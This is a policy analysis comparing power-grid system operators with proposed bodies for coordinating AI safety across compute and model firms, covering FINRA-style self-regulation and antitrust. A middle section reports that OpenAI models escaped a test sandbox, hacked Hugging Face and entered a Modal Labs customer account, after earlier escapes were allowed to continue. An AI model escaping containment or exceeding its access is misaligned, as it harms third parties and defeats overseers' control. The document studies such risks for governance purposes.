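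NESO has also changed how projects join the grid. The old system served developers largely in the order they applied, and the queue had grown to more than 700 GW, far more than Britain could use. In 2025, with Ofgem's approval, NESO began giving priority to projects that were ready to build and fitted the government's energy plans. PJM has less freedom to choose projects this way, partly because its states disagree about which kinds of power plants they want.

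State ownership creates a different risk to independence. In 2024 the new government asked NESO whether its election promise of a clean power system by 2030 was achievable. NESO replied that it was, but only at the limit of what was feasible. The answer may have been correct, but the minister who asked for it also represented NESO's only shareholder. An American operator that gives a governor an unwelcome answer is not disappointing its owner.

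NESO has a short operating record and an even shorter planning record. On the cold evening of January 8, 2025, when there was little wind, it paid some gas plants very high prices to keep enough power available. An outside consultant argued that Britain had come close to a blackout, which NESO denied. NESO was due to publish the national plan for power plants and storage by the end of 2026, but the date has slipped to autumn 2027.

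## Could one body coordinate safety across AI compute and model firms?

The system operators in New York and Britain took over control rooms that were already running. An AI coordinator would have no equivalent to take over, because no organization monitors the data centers of several companies at once. It would have to start with companies that depend on one another for computing power but handle most safety problems separately.

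### Who owns what in late 2026

Google resembles an integrated utility because it designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and builds the Gemini models. It can therefore settle many safety questions internally. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so the same questions involve other companies.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion.

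Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warned in its filing that they could put their own computing needs first, or learn about its business from its orders. Utilities that carried their rivals' power had the same conflict of interest.

Anthropic is now arranging its own data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. But partners will provide the sites and power and manage the buildings, so other companies' staff will still run part of the operation.

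### Safety tasks that cross the boundary

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or monitoring. Protecting weights is one of five safety tasks that model firms and compute firms share.

| Task | What the model firm can do | What the compute firm can do |
|---|---|---|
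| Protect model weights | Limit which employees and programs can use them | Guard the buildings, hardware and network |
| Detect misuse | Check the requests that users send to its service | See accounts, payments, network traffic and the number of chips in use |
| Give notice of large training runs | Describe the model and the planned tests | Confirm how many chips are running, and for how long |
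| Report incidents | Explain what the model did | Supply records of where it ran and what it connected to |
| Suspend service | Close a user's account or withdraw a model | Cut off a customer's chips or network connection |

Anthropic can read the requests a criminal sends to its own service. But if the criminal runs a stolen copy of the model on rented chips, only the cloud provider can see any of this activity, and providers don't normally examine what their customers are computing.

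Theft is a realistic concern. Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Belfield also describes how compute firms could help verify notices of training runs. Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. In one method, they would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unannounced run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the computation. Regulators could halt a run that broke the rules and penalize both the developer and the data center.

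### What already links the firms

Cloud providers' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer who breaks the law or threatens security. The large compute contracts also have exit clauses, but these are too slow for an emergency. For example, from 2027 either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24.

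Companies share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum can't order a member to act, and antitrust law may limit what competitors tell one another.

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends basing a federal law on those laws. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In Europe, a code of practice that many developers have signed gives them five days to report serious security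 breaches, including stolen weights. These rules apply to developers, so they don't require a cloud provider that finds a stolen model to report it.

Governments have also considered making cloud providers check their customers, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. Belfield describes a US duty to report large training runs and data centers, but President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

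### The breach of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed how little these links help when several companies each have part of the information. During internal testing, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and reached the internet. They used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

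Hugging Face announced the breach a few days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026). An OpenAI agent also broke into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer says that Modal's platform was not compromised (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). The customer had left an opening that let outsiders run code on its machines.

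OpenAI later reported that it had seen models escape their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law has a similar gap, because it would require reports only of incidents involving deployed models.

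Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million of computing power. By July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Grid rules require companies to share the data that transmission operators need, but Hugging Face had no similar rule to rely on.

### Why safety policies neglect joint response

Large AI developers publish policies on how they test models and when they would hold one back. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set danger thresholds, but none of them knows in detail what the others would do if one of their models crossed a threshold.

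Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. If a company's defenses stop 99 percent of serious attacks, the chance that at least one of fifty such attacks will succeed is about 40 percent.

According to Mengesha, the main reason for the neglect is that a company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Managers also like to keep their options open, and a published plan limits them. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. In experiments on climate risk, players who would have preferred to cooperate stopped doing so when they didn't know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe.

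Other sectors have developed tools for joint response, and Mengesha borrows three of them:

- **A standing meeting place.** In the United States, a designated federal agency leads each critical infrastructure sector and regularly brings its owners and operators together.
- **A deadline for warnings.** The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a fixed time.
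- **A common vocabulary.** The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events lets people in different countries judge quickly how serious an accident is.

Mengesha proposes a public registry that combines these ideas. An independent panel would write scenarios. Model firms, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between plans, and companies could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised.

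In Ohio in 2003, such a registry might have revealed that MISO and PJM had no procedure for an overload near their border, and that FirstEnergy couldn't shed load automatically. But it wouldn't have fixed MISO's software or settled whether MISO could give FirstEnergy orders.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they can't carry out, but thinks disclosure could improve coordination even without binding commitments. The electricity industry's record gives some reason to doubt this, since FirstEnergy knew the voluntary rules and broke several of them.

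### Stolen weights at three cloud providers

Suppose a model firm, M, has built a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and has not released it. A thief copies the weights and runs them under false names at three cloud providers, A, B and C. On Monday at 9 a.m., A's security staff notice that a customer's machines are attacking a water utility.

| | Who knows | Who can act, and under what authority | What a coordinator would add |
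|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | A knows about the attack but not which model is behind it; M, B and C know nothing | A can suspend the account under its customer terms | A way to reach every model firm and cloud provider at once, and a single time for cutting off the thief |
| First day | M recognizes its model; B finds a suspicious account; C isn't sure | Each provider can suspend its own customers; police can seek a warrant; M can ask the providers for help or go to court | Binding orders to suspend particular accounts, with protection from lawsuits |
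| First week | Investigators find a copy abroad and the security flaw that the thief used | Foreign authorities can act against the provider abroad; M can repair its own systems | A duty to warn other model firms about the flaw, and checks that they have fixed it |

If A suspends the account immediately, it stops the attack from its own machines but alerts the thief, who can start moving the weights out of B and C. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in about 13 minutes. It would be better for all three providers to act at the same moment, but A doesn't know that B and C are involved.

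A coordinator could give B and C the payment details and network addresses that A has found and ask them to search for matches. It would also have to decide how long A should wait before cutting off the attack. If the attack could poison the city's water, A should do so immediately, even if the thief escapes with a copy. A reliability coordinator faces a similar choice when deciding whether to shed load before it fully understands a failure.

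Identifying the model may take longer than suspending the account. M could send the providers a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights file. But changing a single weight gives the file a different fingerprint, and providers can't read files that a customer has encrypted. M might recognize the model more reliably from its answers to test questions, but it would need access to the thief's running copy.

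By Monday evening M knows more than anyone about what the model can do, but it has no authority over the three providers. C hesitates because it could lose a lawsuit if it cuts off an innocent customer. A coordinator's orders would have to be as binding as operating instructions are in electricity, and providers that carry them out would need the same protection from lawsuits that grid operators have.

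OpenAI has asked for part of this, namely legal certainty for companies that share threat intelligence. That would make it easier for A to warn B and C, but it wouldn't require B and C to act on the warning.

By Friday all three providers have suspended the accounts. A national coordinator cannot reach the copy abroad, but the suspensions still limit how many copies the thief can run. If each running copy of the model needs eight chips and the thief was renting 800, the thief could run 100 copies at once on the rented chips, but only one on eight chips at home.

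M's investigators also find that the thief got in through a flaw in software that other model firms use. M may want to keep this quiet to protect its reputation. The coordinator could require M to warn the other firms, which might prevent another theft even if nobody recovers the stolen weights.

### A quantity that everyone can measure

Operators in every control room on an interconnection see the same frequency. The nearest equivalent in AI is the number of operations used to train a model. A compute firm and a model firm can both estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. If 30,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, they will reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days.

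Belfield describes 10^26 operations as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Training runs of this size have needed so many chips that regulators could concentrate on a few very large companies.

But a count of training calculations describes how a company made a model, while frequency shows the present state of the whole grid. If a thief runs a stolen copy of a model on eight chips, no shared measurement changes. A developer could also divide a training run among three providers, so that each saw only a third of the total. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or better ways of training a model across several sites, would weaken the approach. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable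 models. The count can therefore support advance notice of training runs, but it would be little help in an emergency.

### An agreed list of failures

The N-1 criterion lets grid operators compile most of their contingency list mechanically. An AI coordinator could begin with a short list, such as stolen weights, a model that escapes from a test, and a hacker who controls a cloud provider's systems. Each case would require similar first steps to find the machines, save the records and stop the activity, so the companies could practice one basic response without predicting exactly what will go wrong.

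Mengesha doubts that AI failures can be neatly listed. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but could not improve itself, companies might disagree about how dangerous it was. Nobody can calculate what a thief will do with a model the way a grid operator can calculate how power will flow after each failure. A list of AI failures would be good enough for drills, but a company couldn't use it to work out how much safety margin to keep.

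The grid's own lists have gaps too, as the data center disconnections in Virginia showed.

### Levers that work quickly

A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes. It can target a single customer, while load shedding cuts off whole neighborhoods. A mistaken suspension is often easy to reverse, although the customer may lose work. Because a few companies control most of the advanced chips, a coordinator could reach much of the market by contacting them.

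The weakness of a single coordinating body is that models can be copied. Disconnecting a power plant removes its output from the grid, but suspending one copy of a stolen model does not affect the others, including any abroad or on the thief's own machines. Open models cannot be recalled once released, because anyone can download their weights, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Perrigo reported in July that people widely saw open models as three to six months behind the closed models that broke into Hugging Face. If that gap holds, controlling the most capable closed models may delay the wider spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

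Companies can also move legitimate work between providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips and clouds. If a regulator ordered one provider to stop a training run, the company might move the run to another, so the order would have to cover all of them. A coordinator could issue such an order to every provider in its jurisdiction, but some providers abroad would probably remain outside it.

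### Members who suffer from each other's failures

Like neighboring utilities, AI companies can suffer from one another's mistakes. The July breach affected Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs, neither of which had built the models. Suppliers also have money at stake in their customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Amazon can own up to 12 percent of the company. A disaster at Anthropic would hurt both and could lead to strict rules for the whole industry.

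Yet an AI company can also gain from a rival's failure by winning the rival's customers. In the stolen-weights example, the immediate victim was a water utility that had no part in building or hosting the model. A supplier may also hesitate to suspend a large customer it has invested in, because doing so could reduce both its income and the value of its investment.

The law could hold a company liable for more of the harm it causes. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable if their poor security lets someone else cause damage, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility. They also cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver, even though other tugs commonly lacked one. Following the industry's usual practice therefore might not protect an AI company from liability.

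If M expected to pay for the damage from stolen weights, it would have more reason to guard them and to help stop the thief. But it would also have more reason to deny that the weights were its own, so liability would work better alongside a duty to report.

### Paying for reserves

An AI coordinator would need its own reserves of on-call staff, monitoring tools and computing power. It could use the spare computing power to examine a suspect model, or to keep a hospital's systems running if its AI provider had to shut down.

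Funding such a body should be fairly easy, because compute firms already measure what they sell. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft run for about ten years. A 0.1 percent charge on these commitments would raise about $28 million a year from Anthropic alone.

But nobody currently has to pay for such a reserve, and computing power is scarce. Anthropic described the market for it as "intensely competitive" in its filing. Pauses would also be expensive, because Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments averaging about $76 million a day. If a safety order left a tenth of that capacity idle for a week, Anthropic would pay about $53 million for chips it couldn't use. A company facing that bill would probably argue against the order, unless the coordinator had agreed in advance to share the cost.

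It is also unclear how large the reserve should be. A grid operator can start with enough to cover the loss of its largest plant, but an AI coordinator has no equivalent figure.

### Enough incidents to learn from

Power lines and plants fail often enough for grid operators to practice routine responses, even though large blackouts are rare. AI companies also have many small incidents, such as hijacked accounts and models that behave badly in tests. If OpenAI had been required to report the sandbox escapes it saw in late May, other companies could have checked their own tests, and Hugging Face might have had some warning. Mengesha also recommends regular exercises, which would let companies find weaknesses before they cause harm.

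But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a lesson from one may not apply to the next, whereas an electrical transformer behaves in much the same way for decades. Mengesha also warns that future incidents may be more severe and leave less time to respond, which makes learning by trial and error dangerous.

Frequent incidents don't guarantee that companies will learn from them, as the repeated blackouts involving trees showed.

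## How do the AI oversight bodies now proposed compare with a system operator?

Since 2024, companies, officials and researchers have proposed several bodies to oversee advanced AI. Most would write standards and check whether companies met them, which is what NERC does for the grid. None would have a control room to direct several companies during an emergency, as a system operator or reliability coordinator does.

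### From NERC to FINRA

In 2024 Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, made an early case for an AI oversight body modeled on NERC. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he noted that after the 2003 blackout Congress let an industry association write the grid's rules under federal oversight. His reasons were partly political. The US Senate's AI plan of May 2024 favored rules for businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, over rules for developers. Covino compared this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He thought Congress would not accept a conventional regulator for developers but might accept a self-regulator, since Republicans had sponsored a bill for a similar body to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities.

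He suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum and having a technically competent agency oversee it. He conceded that self-regulation in electricity had taken decades to develop.

By 2026 most proposals followed a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm has to belong, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version in April 2026 in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a company that tests its models for longer releases them later and loses customers to competitors. If every company had to meet the same standard, none would lose business by meeting it.

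The idea spread quickly, as Thomas describes in a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In June, Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

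### A stalled order and a private plan

Other technology companies opposed the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Li Jia reported on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the White House had drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke out against new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

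The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

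According to Li, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that CAISI had enough resources. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not said how they would enforce the standards.

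OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a broader, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the White House announced on September 29 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

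Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows the FINRA model well. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization. In October the force told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The six companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors and face January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

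As of early December, the Standards Authority doesn't seem to have launched, and it is unclear whether it would be the organization that Clayton can approve. His approval would give it an official role, but without a new law its standards would still bind only the companies that agreed to them.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares the electricity bodies with Thomas's plan, the most detailed of the proposals, and with the Standards Authority, the one that companies are reportedly building.

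| | System operator | NERC | Thomas's plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Membership is voluntary for utilities, but plants must accept its rules to connect and sell power | All users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid must follow its standards | Every US developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | Nobody |
| Are suppliers of the shared resource included? | Yes, owners of lines and plants | Yes, owners of lines and plants | Compute firms pay a levy but join only if they also develop large models | Google is both a compute firm and a model firm; other membership is undecided |
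| What can it see? | Power flows and voltages across its area, minute by minute | Audits, companies' own reports and records of disturbances | Audits and test results | Probably test results and incident reports |
| Can it give orders in real time? | Yes | No | No, but it could suspend a model for breaking the rules | No such power reported |
| Who supervises it? | FERC, or mainly the state in Texas | FERC | A new federal agency built from part of CAISI | Nobody in government |
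| Who pays? | Users of the grid | Companies that supply electricity customers | Compute firms, which would pass on the cost | Not reported |

The Standards Authority would be most like NERC before 2005, when its rules were still voluntary.

The White House accord covers more of the industry. Its signers include Nvidia, which designs chips, as well as Google and SpaceX, which rent out computing power. But Amazon and Microsoft, two of the companies best placed to cut off a dangerous model, didn't sign.

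### Rules without a control room

In the last section's example, a thief ran a stolen model at three cloud providers. Thomas's self-regulator could have audited the developer's security before the theft and required it to report the theft afterward. But it couldn't have seen the thief's accounts and would have had no authority to make all three providers suspend them at the same moment. It could suspend a model that a member released in violation of its rules, but the thief wouldn't be a member.

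NERC's rule that companies must obey a reliability coordinator works only because a coordinator is on duty to give the orders. An AI standards body could write a similar rule, but it would have no effect until there was a coordinator on duty for AI companies to obey.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a single company. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Thomas considers this approach improvised and reactive, and it gave companies no settled rule to prepare for. The government could also easily identify the models involved, because their developers had announced them.

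Three bills in Congress would make such powers more regular. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require a license before release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies.

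The powers in the SAFE AI Act come closest to those of a reliability coordinator. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, and evaluators inside the companies might notice trouble sooner than annual auditors would. Most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. But all three bills focus on developers and their models, so they don't solve the problem of coordinating cloud providers when nobody yet knows whose model is running.

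### What Thomas takes from electricity

Thomas models his plan mainly on FINRA but takes one part directly from NERC. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and officers from the different companies would form a standing committee. At NERC, a similar committee of technical experts can raise new risks directly with the board. An AI safety officer who approved a model's evaluation would be personally accountable for that approval and might need a license from the self-regulator. The license would remain valid at other companies, which might make it easier for an officer to refuse approval and look for work elsewhere.

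Before the July breach, such a committee could have told other developers about OpenAI's earlier sandbox escapes. But the warning might not have reached Hugging Face, because the committee would include only large developers.

Thomas thinks FERC's authority over NERC is too weak to copy. FERC can order a standard but can't rewrite a poor one, whereas the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both kinds of power: it could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Otherwise, he argues, companies' best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

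The data center standards of 2026 support part of Thomas's argument. FERC's deadline was enough to get a proposal from NERC on time, but the first standards set no minimum for staying connected through a voltage dip. FERC couldn't add one itself, whereas the supervisor he proposes could.

A supervisor with that power could also take over the drafting for political reasons. Thomas would therefore limit its changes to subjects listed in the law and require it to give reasons, invite public comment on its requests and defend disputed decisions in court.

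The third element, a levy on compute firms, resembles the charge a system operator adds to each megawatt-hour, although Thomas doesn't present it as borrowed. The levy would be a percentage of spending on computing, set within legal limits. Compute firms would pass the cost on to their customers, so developers of foreign and open models would contribute whenever someone ran those models on American computers. No single developer could threaten the body's budget by withholding fees.

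Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of 200 would therefore cost $200 million a year, which a 0.1 percent levy on $200 billion of spending would cover. The law would have to specify how to count computing that a company supplies to itself. If the levy applied only to sales, Google would pay nothing on the chips it used for its own models, while a rival that rented the same chips would pay the full levy.

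### Would the companies capture it?

A body that AI companies help run could write weak rules, or rules that keep out competitors. Thomas replies that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. He also expects companies to want their rivals inspected. Each rule costs some companies more than others, so a company that can easily meet a rule gains when the regulator enforces it.

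That incentive could be weaker among a dozen companies than among FINRA's 3,000 members. If every developer finds a test expensive, none has much reason to defend it. Thomas relies mainly on the board to prevent this. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry governors. Only the board could remove a governor. At PJM, the member companies can remove board members, and they removed the chair in 2025.

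Industry would still strongly influence appointments. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. If there were 10 industry governors, any five could block a candidate. Thomas accepts this because he wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule could favor candidates whom the industry expects to be lenient.

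Thomas argues that compliance costs would hardly matter to a new competitor, because training an advanced model already costs billions of dollars. This is convincing for companies that train their own large models, but less so for small companies that adapt open models, whose costs are far lower. Li reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority would make it harder for open-model developers to help set standards. Meta and many of those developers would probably be outside the Authority's first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough.

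The Standards Authority's independence is also uncertain. Li lists several former officials as possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. A candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. New York's ISO bars its board members from any such tie to a market participant, although an adviser has less power than a board member. Some people on the list had not yet been approached.

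### How much public oversight is enough?

Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. The same month the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, objected that public oversight would be too weak. That objection applies most clearly to the Standards Authority, which would have no government supervisor. If its members agreed to weaken a test, no official could send the decision back.

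Thomas's plan answers much of this objection, since a federal agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to punish the self-regulator for failing to enforce. But he notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the party in power. That applies to the SEC and FERC too. He would therefore put most of the independence in the private board, which the president can't dismiss. People who distrust the companies more than they distrust the president will find this a bad tradeoff.

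Thomas concedes that a government regulator could have the same expert staff and steady funding if Congress provided them. But Congress, Thomas argues, has never let a regulator combine industry fees, fast rulemaking and salaries of $1 million, while it has repeatedly given such advantages to self-regulators. The three new bills show growing support for direct regulation, though none has passed Congress yet.

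### Is finance the right model?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers financial regulation a poor model for AI oversight, with good reason. A broker who cheats a customer can usually pay the money back, while Thomas himself says that the worst AI harms would be irreversible. Regulators can also check a trade against its price and the customer's instructions, but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety.

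Thomas replies that Congress has used supervised self-regulation in fields as different as futures trading, electricity and horse racing. He wants to borrow the relationship between industry and government, and to let experts write rules suited to AI. His reply works for standards and audits but doesn't cover emergencies. Copying FINRA alone leaves out the stock exchanges, which run the trading itself and can halt it within moments when prices collapse. Thomas says AI regulation needs "circuit-breaker mechanisms", but he doesn't give his self-regulator a control room from which to use them.

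### Foreign and open models

Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. He argues that foreign staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. Canadian companies take part in NERC because their grids are connected to American ones, and the two governments cooperate on reliability.

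Thomas's plan would bar cloud providers from offering a closed foreign model until the self-regulator had certified the version used in the United States. This is the closest the plan comes to giving compute firms an operating role. The rule would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who could still use the model through a foreign website. Thomas thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

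Open models are harder to control because their developers have no reason to pay for American tests. Thomas would make companies that offer these models in the United States responsible for testing them, and the supervisor could keep a public list of models that had passed. A company using a listed model would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't retrained the model to remove its safeguards. These rules wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy. For the long term, Thomas favors Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

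### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three AI companies agreed to delay their next models for six weeks while they ran a shared safety test, their subscribers could argue that this was an agreement to withhold a better product. If 10 million subscribers each lost $7.50 in value, the damages would be $75 million, which antitrust law would triple to $225 million.

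A good motive might not be a defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because the leaders could have reached the same view independently. But the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown carries legal risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said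 that safety work could go ahead without one.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning a cloud provider about a stolen model hardly affects competition, but agreeing on when to release new models, or how quickly to improve them, affects it directly. A coordinator would therefore have the least legal trouble with emergency warnings and the most with anything that slowed every company at once.

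PJM, a system operator, collects offers from competing power plants, decides how much each will produce and calculates the price they all receive. An unregulated private group that did this would look like a cartel. PJM can do it because FERC approves the tariff that contains the rules and can change them if they become unreasonable. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in a 1922 railroad case, customers generally can't collect triple damages by claiming that an approved rate resulted from a conspiracy.

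Federal regulation doesn't protect everything a utility does from antitrust law. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that Otter Tail Power, a federally regulated utility, broke antitrust law by refusing to carry rivals' power. But a company that sheds load on a coordinator's order under mandatory reliability standards is obeying federal law, so a court is unlikely to treat its action as a private bargain with competitors. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act contains no general antitrust exemption, and NERC still gives people at its meetings guidelines on what competitors may not discuss.

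The Standards Authority would have neither an approved tariff nor a statute behind it. The more firmly it bound its members, the more its rules would look like an agreement among competitors. White House encouragement might not help much. Oil companies once defended a scheme to raise prices by claiming that federal officials knew of it and approved it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not authorized the scheme.

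Thomas wants Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law that sets up the self-regulator. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and protects the participants from antitrust claims. Developers could use an agreement of this kind to write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. The government could then limit its purchases of AI services to companies that followed the approved guidelines. This would pressure companies that want federal contracts, but it would not give anyone the authority to direct a cloud provider during an emergency.
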